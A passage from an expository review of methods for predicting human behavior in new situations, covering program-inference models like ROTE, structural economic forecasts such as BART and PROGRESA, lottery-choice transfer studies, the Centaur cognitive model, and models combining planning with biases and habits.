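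First, a language model reads a record of the agent's observations and actions and writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced it. For the commuter, one program might always turn toward the bridge, and another might turn toward the tunnel if the radio reports a delay. ROTE then gives each program $\lambda$ a probability by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda).$$

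Here $h$ is the record, $o_i$ is what the agent observed at step $i$ and $a_i$ is what it did. The prior $p(\lambda)$ is based on the probability the language model assigned to the program's text. Each program predicts a single action at each step. To allow for mistakes, ROTE gives that action probability $1 - \epsilon$ and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the others. If there are six actions and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's probability by 0.9, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs have equal priors, one that is right on 18 steps out of 20 ends up $45^3$, or about 91,000, times as probable as one that is right on 15.

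ROTE replaces programs that fail to run or that predict almost nothing correctly. It then runs the remaining programs on the current situation and predicts the action with the highest total probability across them. Once it has the programs, it can predict many more steps quickly without using the language model again.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with colored blocks and in a simulated house. They compared it with a behavior-cloning network, with asking a language model for the next action, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and inverse planning to weigh them. ROTE beat all three. The table gives the share of correct predictions for three of the methods, each with the language model that worked best for it. The first two rows show predictions several steps ahead, and the last shows predictions one step ahead.

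| Whose behavior | ROTE | Language model alone | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid world | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the grid world | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| AI agents doing household chores | 54% | 33% | 5% |

These results are evidence against this implementation of inverse planning more than against goal-based prediction. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in the grid world, which has six possible actions, and about 5 percent in the house, which has 19. Inverse planning did little or no better than that, and with two of the three language models it scored zero in every test. A score below chance probably means that the method failed to produce usable predictions at all.

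The transfer test bears most directly on new situations. After observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted the same agent's next ten actions in a different grid without revising its programs. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still significantly better than every alternative.

The agents in this test were scripted, however. Jha and colleagues had written ten of them by hand, mostly to patrol the grid in fixed patterns, such as following the wall counterclockwise. An agent that patrols counterclockwise in one grid will do so in the next because it runs the same code, so a method that recovers the code should transfer well. In the first driving simulation, by contrast, the driver was a planner, and the goal-based model had the advantage. In each case, the model that matched how the researchers had built the agents did well under new conditions, so neither result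 shows which kind of agent people resemble.

The data from human players don't settle that either. The ten people who played the game were acting out the same ten patterns on instruction, so their behavior was more script-like than usual, and the researchers did not test whether programs inferred from people carried over to a new grid. When 25 other people tried to predict the players' moves, their overall accuracy was about the same as ROTE's. ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L shape. People did better on some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also on a clockwise patrol, so the division isn't a clean one. (They had also watched three extra examples of each player, which ROTE had not.)

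Scripts also seem to fit less well as tasks get more complex. In the simulated house, AI agents did chores such as putting away toys without being able to see every room. When the researchers made ROTE describe each agent as a fixed set of states and transitions before writing code, its accuracy fell from 54 to 44 percent. With a different language model, adding this step slightly raised accuracy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better, but their inverse planning baseline was only 5 percent accurate in the simulated house.

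Given these results, the argument that aims transfer better than policies applies only to agents that plan. But a program can also contain a planner. Three of the ten scripted agents search for the best route to a target, and a program that copied one of them exactly would have to include both the target and the search. ROTE's success is therefore a reason to consider mechanistic models that are more structured than a cloned network, including ones that plan some of the time.

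Among these tests, the experiment with recorded traffic gives the best evidence about real people. It favors the goal-based model on unfamiliar roads but doesn't cover the choice of route. Unlike the study of the London Underground strike, none of the tests followed the same people through a change in their circumstances. Forecasts of how people will respond to a new price or program come closer to that.

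## Tests on economic choices and psychology experiments

Economists have sometimes fitted a model to choices people made before a change and then compared its predictions with what people did afterward. This is a harder test than fitting the old data closely because, as Lucas argued, an equation can forecast well under one policy and fail when the policy changes. Most of the models tested this way are goal-based. Economists call them structural models because they try to estimate people's aims and constraints, which should stay the same when a price or rule changes.

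### A railway nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway serving the San Francisco area, was under construction. Transport planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that these models were of little use for predicting the effects of a new railway or a rerouted bus line.

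McFadden modeled individual travelers instead. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and estimated how their choices depended on features of each option, such as cost and travel time. They then described BART by the same features and calculated how many people would choose it. The model was a version of softmax choice, and the calculation was the same as in the forecast for the commuter's ferry. In 1975, when the trains were running, the team went back to the people they had surveyed.

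| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15 percent. That was a weak benchmark, since McFadden describes it as a loose gravity calculation with some boosterism added. The model's other predictions were less accurate than its BART prediction. It put about 4 trips in 100 in the wrong row of the table, mostly by predicting too many bus riders and too few people driving alone.

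McFadden says that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated how much BART would depend on passengers arriving by car or bus. An error like this can cancel out in the total but still make another prediction wrong. For example, the same model would probably have underestimated how many riders BART would lose by closing its parking lots.

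He also offers a reason why forecasts based on self-interest can work even though people misjudge their options. He draws a map of the Bordeaux wine region on which the roads form the Müller-Lyer illusion, making one town look nearer than another that is equally far away. He suggests that few travelers would go to the wrong town, because people have learned to distrust their eyes and add up the distances. In his account, people follow rules that keep their choices close to their interests, so a goal-based model can be approximately right without describing how they choose.

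### An offer to retire early

*Three Models of Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1992) used a pension offer at a large American company to compare models more closely. It studied 993 male office workers aged 50 or over. In 1982 the firm unexpectedly offered employees, mainly those aged 55 to 65, a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. The researchers fitted their models to departures in 1980, then predicted departures in 1982 among the 800 men still at the firm.

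In the option value model, a worker compares retiring now with retiring at each later age up to 70. If $V(r)$ is the value today of the income he would get by retiring at age $r$, he stays as long as

$$\max_{r > \text{now}} E[V(r)] - E[V(\text{now})] > 0.$$

The dynamic programming model also assumes he takes into account that he can change his mind as he learns more. Suppose he has two future options, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, independently of the other. Each is worth 50 on average, so the future is worth 50 in the option value model. But if he can wait to learn what each option is worth and then take the better one, he gets 100 three times in four, so the future is worth 75 in the dynamic programming model.

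The third model was a probit, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Lumsdaine and colleagues tried ten sets of inputs, including age, expected pay, and the pension and Social Security benefits a man would gain by working one more year.

The table shows the percentage of men at several ages who left the firm in a year. The offer was in force only in the last two columns.

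| Age | Actual, 1981 | Actual, 1982 | Option value forecast, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 |

The model correctly predicted a large response, but it predicted too many departures among the younger men and too few among the older ones. The dynamic programming models did about as well. The probits did much worse, although some had fitted the 1980 data better. The next table gives a chi-square measure of the gap between predicted and actual departures at each age, where a lower number means a better fit.

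| Model | Misfit in 1980 | Misfit under the 1982 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Probit using age and the calculated gain from waiting | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit using pay, pension and Social Security | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal errors | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The two probits failed in opposite directions. The one that used age predicted almost no response to the firm's bonus, because its predictions were based only on the ages at which men usually leave. The one that used pay and benefits greatly overestimated the response. Lumsdaine and colleagues point out that this probit covers only one year ahead, while the other two models include every possible retirement date. A man deciding whether to give up this year's bonus also has to consider the rest of his career.

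This result favors models that replan, but it doesn't confirm their assumptions about people's aims. The two main versions of the dynamic programming model differ in the shape of their random errors. The first implies that these men value a dollar next year at 62 cents today and the second at 92 cents, yet both predicted the response to the bonus fairly well. Their predictions differ more for other changes. When the researchers simulated ending early Social Security benefits, the share of 62-year-olds retiring fell from 26.9 to 17.7 percent in the first version and from 24.1 to 20.5 percent in the second.

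The models also predicted retirement at age 65 poorly. In 1980, 85 percent of the men that age left, while the option value model predicted 35 percent. Only 20 men were in that group, but Lumsdaine and colleagues had found the same gap in every group of employees they had studied. They call it an effect of age 65 itself, unrelated to pay or benefits. A mechanistic model could represent it as a custom or a default, like the 3 percent rate that savers kept in the automatic enrollment studies.

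### Paying families to send children to school

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Unlike the pension bonus, which changed an existing plan, PROGRESA was new to the families involved. The payments and other aid came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To evaluate the program, the government chose at random which of 506 villages would join first.

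Todd and Wolpin used the experiment to check a goal-based model in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), and published a later version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child will study, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated the parents' aims only from families who were not receiving the subsidy, which were those in the comparison villages and those in the program villages before the payments started.

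None of these families had ever been paid for a child's attendance, so the model's predictions about payments were based on children's wages. Suppose a child could earn 300 pesos by working, and the program pays 100 pesos if he goes to school. The family has its other income plus 300 if he works, and its other income plus 100 if he studies. A family with no subsidy faces the same choice if its other income is 100 pesos higher and its child could earn only 200. Families whose children could earn different wages therefore provide evidence about how families would respond to a subsidy.

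The argument depends on parents treating a peso from the program like a peso from a child's work. They might not, for example, if they regard a child's earnings as partly the child's own. Todd and Wolpin could not test this assumption without data on families who had received the subsidy.

For girls aged 12 to 15 in the program villages in 1998, the model predicted an attendance rate of 74.9 percent, and the actual rate was 74.4 percent. For boys, it predicted 77.1 percent, and the actual rate was 76.3 percent. These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because most of the children would have gone to school without the subsidy. The subsidy's effect is harder to predict. The model predicted that it would raise girls' attendance in the program villages by 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the comparison used. The model predicted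 a similar rise for boys, but the experimental estimates were smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The errors were larger for children who had fallen behind but finished sixth grade. The model overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment's estimates for these small groups are imprecise. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land. When families with land are included, the program's effect on boys is larger and closer to its effect on girls.

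Todd and Wolpin's model was not compared with a statistical one because, they explain, there was no earlier variation in subsidies to extrapolate from. The simplest alternative, a forecast of no change, would have missed the whole rise among girls. Improving on that forecast is a modest achievement, but behavioral cloning would not have done it, since a policy fitted to families without subsidies has no input for a subsidy.

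The model can also compare programs that nobody tried. It predicts that the actual subsidy, if available throughout a couple's marriage, would add 0.54 years to the average child's schooling. Paying only for sixth grade and above, with larger payments so that the total cost stayed the same, would add a further 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys. The experiment couldn't test this alternative because every village in the program had the same payment schedule. The model's success with the actual schedule doesn't guarantee that its prediction for the alternative is right, because the alternative moves money toward the older children, including those whose response the model had overestimated.

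### Are the successes selected?

Three good forecasts are weak evidence if researchers made many and published only the accurate ones. Subtler selection can happen within one study. Building a structural model involves many choices that theory doesn't settle, such as the form of the parents' utility function, and Todd and Wolpin acknowledge choosing that form partly by how well it fitted the data. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* calls this problem "structural data mining".

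Withholding data helps test a model, because a model tailored to one set of observations should do worse on another. But the Mexican data were withheld only from the estimation, so the researchers could still see them. Other economists had already evaluated the program, and its results could have influenced the model's design, even unintentionally. Lumsdaine and colleagues also knew how many men had taken the bonus. Of the three forecasts, only McFadden's was made before the event.

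Withholding data also has a drawback. If the model's form were certain, using all the observations would give the most precise estimates. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* therefore treats withholding data as a practice that needs justification, and justifies it by the risk of data mining. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, recommend using some of the experimental variation to estimate the model and reserving some to test it. They regard randomized trials as the best opportunity for such tests.

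Researchers do publish unfavorable results. Todd and Wolpin mention an earlier study in which Keane and Wolpin used young men's careers to forecast their later occupations. Keane and Wolpin's structural model predicted white-collar employment better than a competing statistical model did, but it was worse at predicting blue-collar employment.

A stronger reply comes from Boston, where researchers published their forecasts before the school system changed. In 2013, the city was considering several plans to change which public schools each family could apply to. *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* describes how economists estimated families' preferences from past applications and forecast the outcome of each plan, and how officials and the public used these forecasts to compare them. The new system took effect in 2014.

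Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, found that these forecasts did not consistently beat a much simpler heuristic. This was mainly because the economists had wrongly predicted the applicants' characteristics, which are needed along with their preferences to forecast applications to each school. With the correct characteristics, the models consistently beat the heuristic. Refitting them to choices made after the reform didn't significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that families' preferences hadn't changed.

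This is good evidence that a goal-based model can describe stable preferences, but stable preferences are not enough for a good forecast. Even with a perfect model of the commuter, the city would predict the wrong number of cars in the tunnel if it misjudged how many people like her would be driving next year.

All these choices also favored replanning. Retiring, choosing a school and sending a child to work are important decisions, and in each case people had heard about the new terms. Commuting is more routine, but a new railway is hard to overlook. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to small changes they may not notice.

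### Putting a price on lotteries

Each study so far concerns one change, but testing whether economic models carry over to new settings in general requires many settings. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. Everyone had reported what guaranteed amount of money was worth as much to them as a given lottery.

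They compared two economic models with two general-purpose "black-box" methods. Expected utility theory assumes that a person weighs the usefulness of each prize by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory adds systematic distortions. For a lottery that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $z_2$, it gives the value

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1 - w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

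The function $v$ gives the value of a prize and can treat gains and losses differently. The function $w$ replaces the true probability with a decision weight. For instance, if $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, a 1 percent chance counts as about 6 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 79 percent. Prospect theory is a goal-based model with biases built in, so its successes are not evidence that people weigh chances correctly.

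The black-box methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to data from similar lotteries. Neither includes any assumption about money or risk.

Within a group, the black boxes were slightly more accurate. Each had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

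Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. Let $e(f_A, S_B)$ be the error of a model fitted to group A when it predicts the answers of group B. Besides this raw error in dollars, they calculated two ratios:

$$\text{deterioration} = \frac{e(f_A, S_B)}{e(f_B, S_B)}, \qquad \text{shortfall} = \frac{e(f_A, S_B)}{\min_m e(f^{\,m}_B, S_B)}.$$

Deterioration is the transferred model's error divided by the error of the same model fitted directly to group B. Shortfall is the transferred model's error divided by the error of whichever method $m$ fits group B best. A value of 1 means nothing was lost by using data from elsewhere, and 2 means the error doubled.

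There are $44 \times 43 = 1{,}892$ ways to choose a training group and a test group. For each method, Andrews and colleagues reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. If the groups resemble random draws from some larger population of groups, the error for a new pair will fall in this range with a probability of at least

$$(2 \times 0.95 - 1) \times \frac{44 - 1}{44 + 1} = 0.86.$$

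The ranges for raw error extended roughly twice as high for the black boxes as for the economic models, and the difference was even larger for shortfall. The ranges overlapped, so a black box often transferred well. But the random forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

Two further tests by Andrews and colleagues suggest that the black boxes transferred poorly because the lotteries changed, rather than because the models had learned quirks of the people they were trained on. Both tests used data from one of the 14 papers, in which people in 30 countries faced nearly the same 28 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues transferred models between countries, all the methods had almost the same range of raw errors. When they pooled the countries and transferred models from one lottery to another,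 the economic models did far better than the black boxes.

An example from the paper shows why. Suppose people say that a 50 percent chance of $10 is worth $3 to them. A decision tree fitted to that answer predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected utility model fits the answer if the utility of a prize is proportional to its dollar amount raised to a power of about 0.58. For a new lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $10, the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize, while expected utility predicts about $10.90. In the example, people say this lottery is worth $11.

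The actual results follow this pattern. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the methods were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error was 5.5 times that of prospect theory by a simple summary measure, compared with 1.4 times when they were trained on the other groups.

A reward function lets a modeler extrapolate in the same way, from trips the commuter has taken to ones she hasn't. But in these experiments, different people answered questions about different lotteries, and no one's circumstances changed. The results therefore can't show how one person's answers would shift if, say, she lost her job or had to answer in two seconds.

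### Networks trained on thousands of gambles

A black-box model might predict choices better with far more data. Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on more than 13,000 gambling problems and trained neural networks to predict them. The networks least constrained by theory predicted best, and the researchers then derived a readable theory of choice from them.

*Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024), from TU Darmstadt, tested how well such networks carry over to other experiments by combining several models with several datasets. Some networks were the most accurate on the 2021 data but failed to predict choices in smaller psychological experiments.

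*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) traces the difference to noise. Some gambles are so plainly worse than their alternatives that nobody paying attention should choose them. On those problems, the choices of the online participants in the 2021 dataset were unusually close to an even split. A network trained on these data learns that people are often indecisive, which was true of those participants on that occasion. The researchers reproduced much of the effect by adding structured noise to the predictions of a network trained on laboratory data.

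More data of the same kind would not have removed this bias. A forecaster also needs to know which part of a pattern comes from how people value gambles and which part comes from how carefully they answered. In the drift-diffusion model, a bored participant may have a low drift rate but ordinary aims. If the next experiment pays better or takes place in a laboratory, only the drift rate is likely to change.

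### A language model trained on psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model of this kind that covers much more than gambling. The researchers took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything a participant saw and did, but the training adjusted the model only to predict the participant's choices.

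The researchers first tested Centaur on people who had taken part in the same experiments but were left out of the training data. Its average negative log-likelihood per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 64 percent, while the other two gave them roughly 57 and 56 percent.

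Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in three further tests that differed from its training data. The first changed the story of the two-step task, replacing the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets. The second changed the task itself, adding a third option to a two-option gambling game. The third used logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

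These results go well beyond what the networks trained on gambles could do, but some of the changes are harder for a model to handle than others. A new story doesn't change the best strategy, so a model that has learned how people usually play the two-step task only needs to recognize the task. None of the tests changed a participant's goal partway through.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Wei Liu and Nai Ding, 2025) tested whether the model uses the instructions at all. In one condition the instructions were removed from the transcripts, and in another they were replaced with an order to always give a particular answer. A person would presumably obey that order. Centaur largely kept predicting the original participants' choices, and on several tasks it still did so better than the psychologists' models. Its predictions were generally best with the original instructions, so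 the text had some influence.

One explanation is that a transcript contains a lot of information besides its instructions. People repeat themselves, so their earlier choices help predict the next one. Someone who has seen the commuter take the bridge on 89 mornings can predict the ninetieth without knowing that she is going to work. A predictor that relies on earlier choices will do well on held-out participants and new cover stories, but fail when an instruction gives people a different aim.

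Defenders of Centaur can fairly object that the altered transcripts are artificial. They combine an instruction to give one answer with a long record of a person not giving it, which never happens in a real experiment, and a human reader might also trust the record over the instruction. Liu and Ding did not test people under the new instructions, so, as in the kitchen game, they compared the model's answers with what people would obviously do. Still, an intervention often creates this kind of conflict between a person's record and her new situation. For example, the commuter's record of 100 mornings suggests that she will take the bridge, and the news of the delay is the only reason to predict that she will take the tunnel.

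Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a different problem in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people typically recall about seven, and that a prompt could make it give reaction times of one millisecond. Centaur had learned which choices people make in the 160 experiments without learning the limits that produce those choices. A mechanistic model of memory would fail at 256 digits because its store would be full.

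Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a whole session, because a model's errors can compound over the session. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's simulated play resembled people's in several tasks, including the two-step task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) agreed that Centaur's predictions were accurate but found that the behavior it generated differed systematically from human data. This difference matters when forecasting how people will respond to a new policy, because there is no record of their responses to feed back into the model.

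The devaluation experiments could provide a fairer test of how Centaur uses instructions. In the shock experiment by de Wit and colleagues, people learned partway through that one wrist would receive no more shocks. Researchers could give Centaur the transcript up to that announcement and ask it to predict the next response. Based on the earlier trials, it would predict that the person presses the pedal, but based on the announcement, it would predict that they stop. Here, researchers could compare the prediction with real people's choices.

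## Models that combine goals with habits and biases

People plan, but with biases, and sometimes they repeat a routine instead. Many models therefore include both goals and the processes that distort or replace planning. These models usually fit past behavior better than models that include only planning. The main objection is that their flexibility makes their predictions about new situations less precise, because more combinations of goals and processes fit the same past behavior.

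### A planner with a named bias

Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day take the $100 rather than wait another day. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal by dividing the value of an outcome by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets how steeply value falls. If $k$ is 1 per day, the $110 is initially worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23, but on the thirtieth day the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100.

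Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this bias into a planner that chooses by softmax. The expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, at delay $d$, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where $U$ is the immediate utility, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A naive planner assumes that it will later rank its options as it does now. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices correctly, including the ones it would now regret.

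In their example, a walker values a vegetarian cafe above a donut store. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 to her, the donut store is worth 6, and $k$ is 1 per minute. She can reach the cafe in six minutes by a street that passes the donut store after four minutes, or in seven minutes by a detour that avoids the store.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the donut store's door |
|---|---|---|
| Donut store | 1.20 | 6.00 |
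| Cafe by the short street | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Cafe by the detour | 1.25 | – |

An ideal planner, who doesn't discount, takes the short street past the donut store and eats at the cafe. A naive planner sets out for the cafe by the same street but stops for a donut. A sophisticated planner knows she would stop for a donut on the short street, so she takes the detour.

If the donut store closes, all three take the short street to the cafe. If roadworks block the detour, the sophisticated planner settles for a donut, while the other two act as before.

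Evans and colleagues also combine the planner with Bayes' rule to jointly infer a person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise from their choices. In one example, an agent goes to a donut store twice and to the cafe once. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The two models would make different forecasts if the agent had to order lunch a day ahead, when temptation is weak.

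This approach works only if the modeler's list of biases includes the right one, and even then a few actions often fit several explanations. The walker on the detour might be avoiding temptation, or she might be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area, showed them earlier trips to the cafe, and asked them to explain paths like these. The participants rated temptation as the best explanation. The model's inferences are therefore somewhat like those of human observers, but the researchers invented the paths, so this doesn't show that the model predicts what real walkers do.

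### Learning the bias from data

A modeler who doesn't know which biases a person has can try to learn the person's whole way of planning. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, treat it as a function $D$ that turns an environment $w$ and a reward function $r$ into a policy:

$$\pi = D(w, r).$$

The planner $D$ is a neural network whose layers are modeled on the steps of an ordinary planning algorithm. To predict behavior after the environment changes, the modeler runs the same planner with the same rewards in the new environment.

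Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't separate the planner from the rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they tried two further assumptions. When they assumed that the modeler already knows the person's rewards in some tasks, they trained the planner, a neural network, on those tasks, then held it fixed while searching for the rewards that best explained behavior in the others. When they instead assumed that the person is close to optimal, they first trained the network to copy simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

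They tested both methods on simulated agents in small grid worlds. One agent was optimal, five had biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and each of the six also had a noisy version. They scored each method by how much of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

| How the modeler treats the agent's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
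| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% |

All four methods used the same type of network, which planned imperfectly. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed the agent was optimal, the score for the optimal agent rose from about 87 to 98 percent. The exact planner also scored at least 96 percent for four of the five biased agents without noise, although its assumption was wrong for them. But it scored only 9 percent for the agent whose sole flaw was noise. Assuming optimality therefore worked better than learning a planner only when the assumption was nearly right.

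When the researchers trained the planner and rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, the inferred rewards were almost useless, with a score of 2.6 percent. Yet this version was the best at predicting what agents would do after the walls of the grid moved. It predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner.

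The errors from a wrong planner and wrong rewards can apparently cancel out even in a new environment. They would be less likely to cancel out if the change affected the rewards. For example, to predict how an agent would respond to a new prize, a modeler would have to add the prize to inferred rewards that have little to do with the agent's real ones.

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way in every task, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, the commuter might be too optimistic about driving times but realistic about train times.

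### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong assumption about people's biases affects inferences about their rewards. They simulated people by changing one part of the planning equation at a time, for example shortening the planning horizon or inflating the chance of good outcomes. An observer then used Bayes' rule to infer each simulated person's rewards.

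Treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping the prior probabilities. An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. Even mistaking one form of shortsightedness for another did less harm than assuming noisy rationality.

In one of their examples, a shortsighted person takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond the planning horizon. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the larger reward can't be much better than the small one. If somebody then moved the larger reward close to the person, this observer would underestimate how likely the person is to choose it.

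A person's bias can make their aims easier to infer if the observer knows about it. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Guessing among the four equally likely reward functions gives an average log loss of 1.386 (lower is better). The observer's loss was 1.383 for the farsighted drivers, so it learned almost nothing from their behavior, and 0.690 for the shortsighted ones. However, the observer knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned, which nobody knows about a real driver.

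### Choosing between habit and planning

A bias distorts planning, while a habit can replace it. Since experiments suggest that people use both stored values and planning, a forecaster needs to know which will control the next choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on whichever system is more certain. Each system has an average estimate $\bar Q$ of an action's value and a variance $\sigma^2$ that measures its uncertainty. The value that guides the choice is

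$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) & \text{if } \sigma^2_{\text{plan}} < \sigma^2_{\text{habit}}, \\ \bar Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and softmax then picks an action. The rule resembles the methods for switching between driving predictors, except that here the switching happens inside the person.

Which system is more certain depends on the amount of training, the complexity of the task and how often the world changes. Planning is more certain early in training, because a single experience immediately changes the value of every action that could lead to the same place, while stored values update only one step back at a time. With more training, stored values become as certain as planning. They can then become more certain for actions several steps from the reward, since each step of looking ahead adds error. Complicated tasks favor planning because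 they leave less experience for each stored value. Frequent changes in the world also favor planning, because old experience soon becomes irrelevant and planning makes better use of what remains.

In simulations, this rule reproduced the general pattern of results from rats. After long training, simulated rats kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value. But they still adjusted how often they checked the food tray, which is one step closer to the reward, and they adjusted their lever pressing when they had to learn about two actions and two foods.

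On ordinary mornings, the bridge is worth −20 and the tunnel −25 under both the commuter's planner and her stored values, so we can't tell from her record which system controls her choices. Suppose she hears that the bridge now takes 30 minutes. The planner's value for the bridge falls to −30, but the stored value stays at −20. She takes the bridge with probability 0.10 if the planner controls her choice and 0.90 if habit does.

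Daw and colleagues also mention a softer rule that averages the two values according to their certainty. The weight on planning is then

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{habit}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{habit}} + \sigma^2_{\text{plan}}}.$$

If the variance is 4 for planning and 1 for the stored value, $w$ is 0.2, the bridge is worth −22, and she takes it with probability 0.79. But if news of the delay makes her less sure of her routine and raises the variance of the stored value to 16, $w$ becomes 0.8 and the probability falls to 0.21. A modeler who estimated the weight from minor everyday delays and assumed it stayed the same would make a very inaccurate forecast.

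It is unclear from the original model whether news would have this effect. Daw and colleagues expect unexpected changes in a task to favor planning, but in their simulations a well-trained habit still controls behavior after the food loses its value. Most people in the devaluation experiments adjusted as soon as they knew about the change. To predict this quick adjustment, the model would need some way for news to reduce confidence in a habit.

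The weight a person gives to planning over stored values can also change when the task stays the same. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people rely less on planning and more on stored values. Disrupting the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. A weight measured in a rested volunteer may therefore not apply to the same person when tired or distracted.

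### Flexible learners guided by theory

Another approach keeps the structure of an economic theory and uses a flexible machine-learning model to fill in the parts the theory leaves open. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews several versions. In one, a neural network learns prospect theory's two curves from data, one for the value of a prize and one for the weight of a probability. In another, a network estimates how a model's parameters vary between people. For commuters, it might use age and income to estimate how much each driver minds a minute on the road, and the usual softmax formula would then use that estimate. When the bridge slows down, the modeler changes only the travel time. The forecast is still wrong if the drivers aren't comparing routes, because the network can't correct the part of the theory the modeler has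 fixed.

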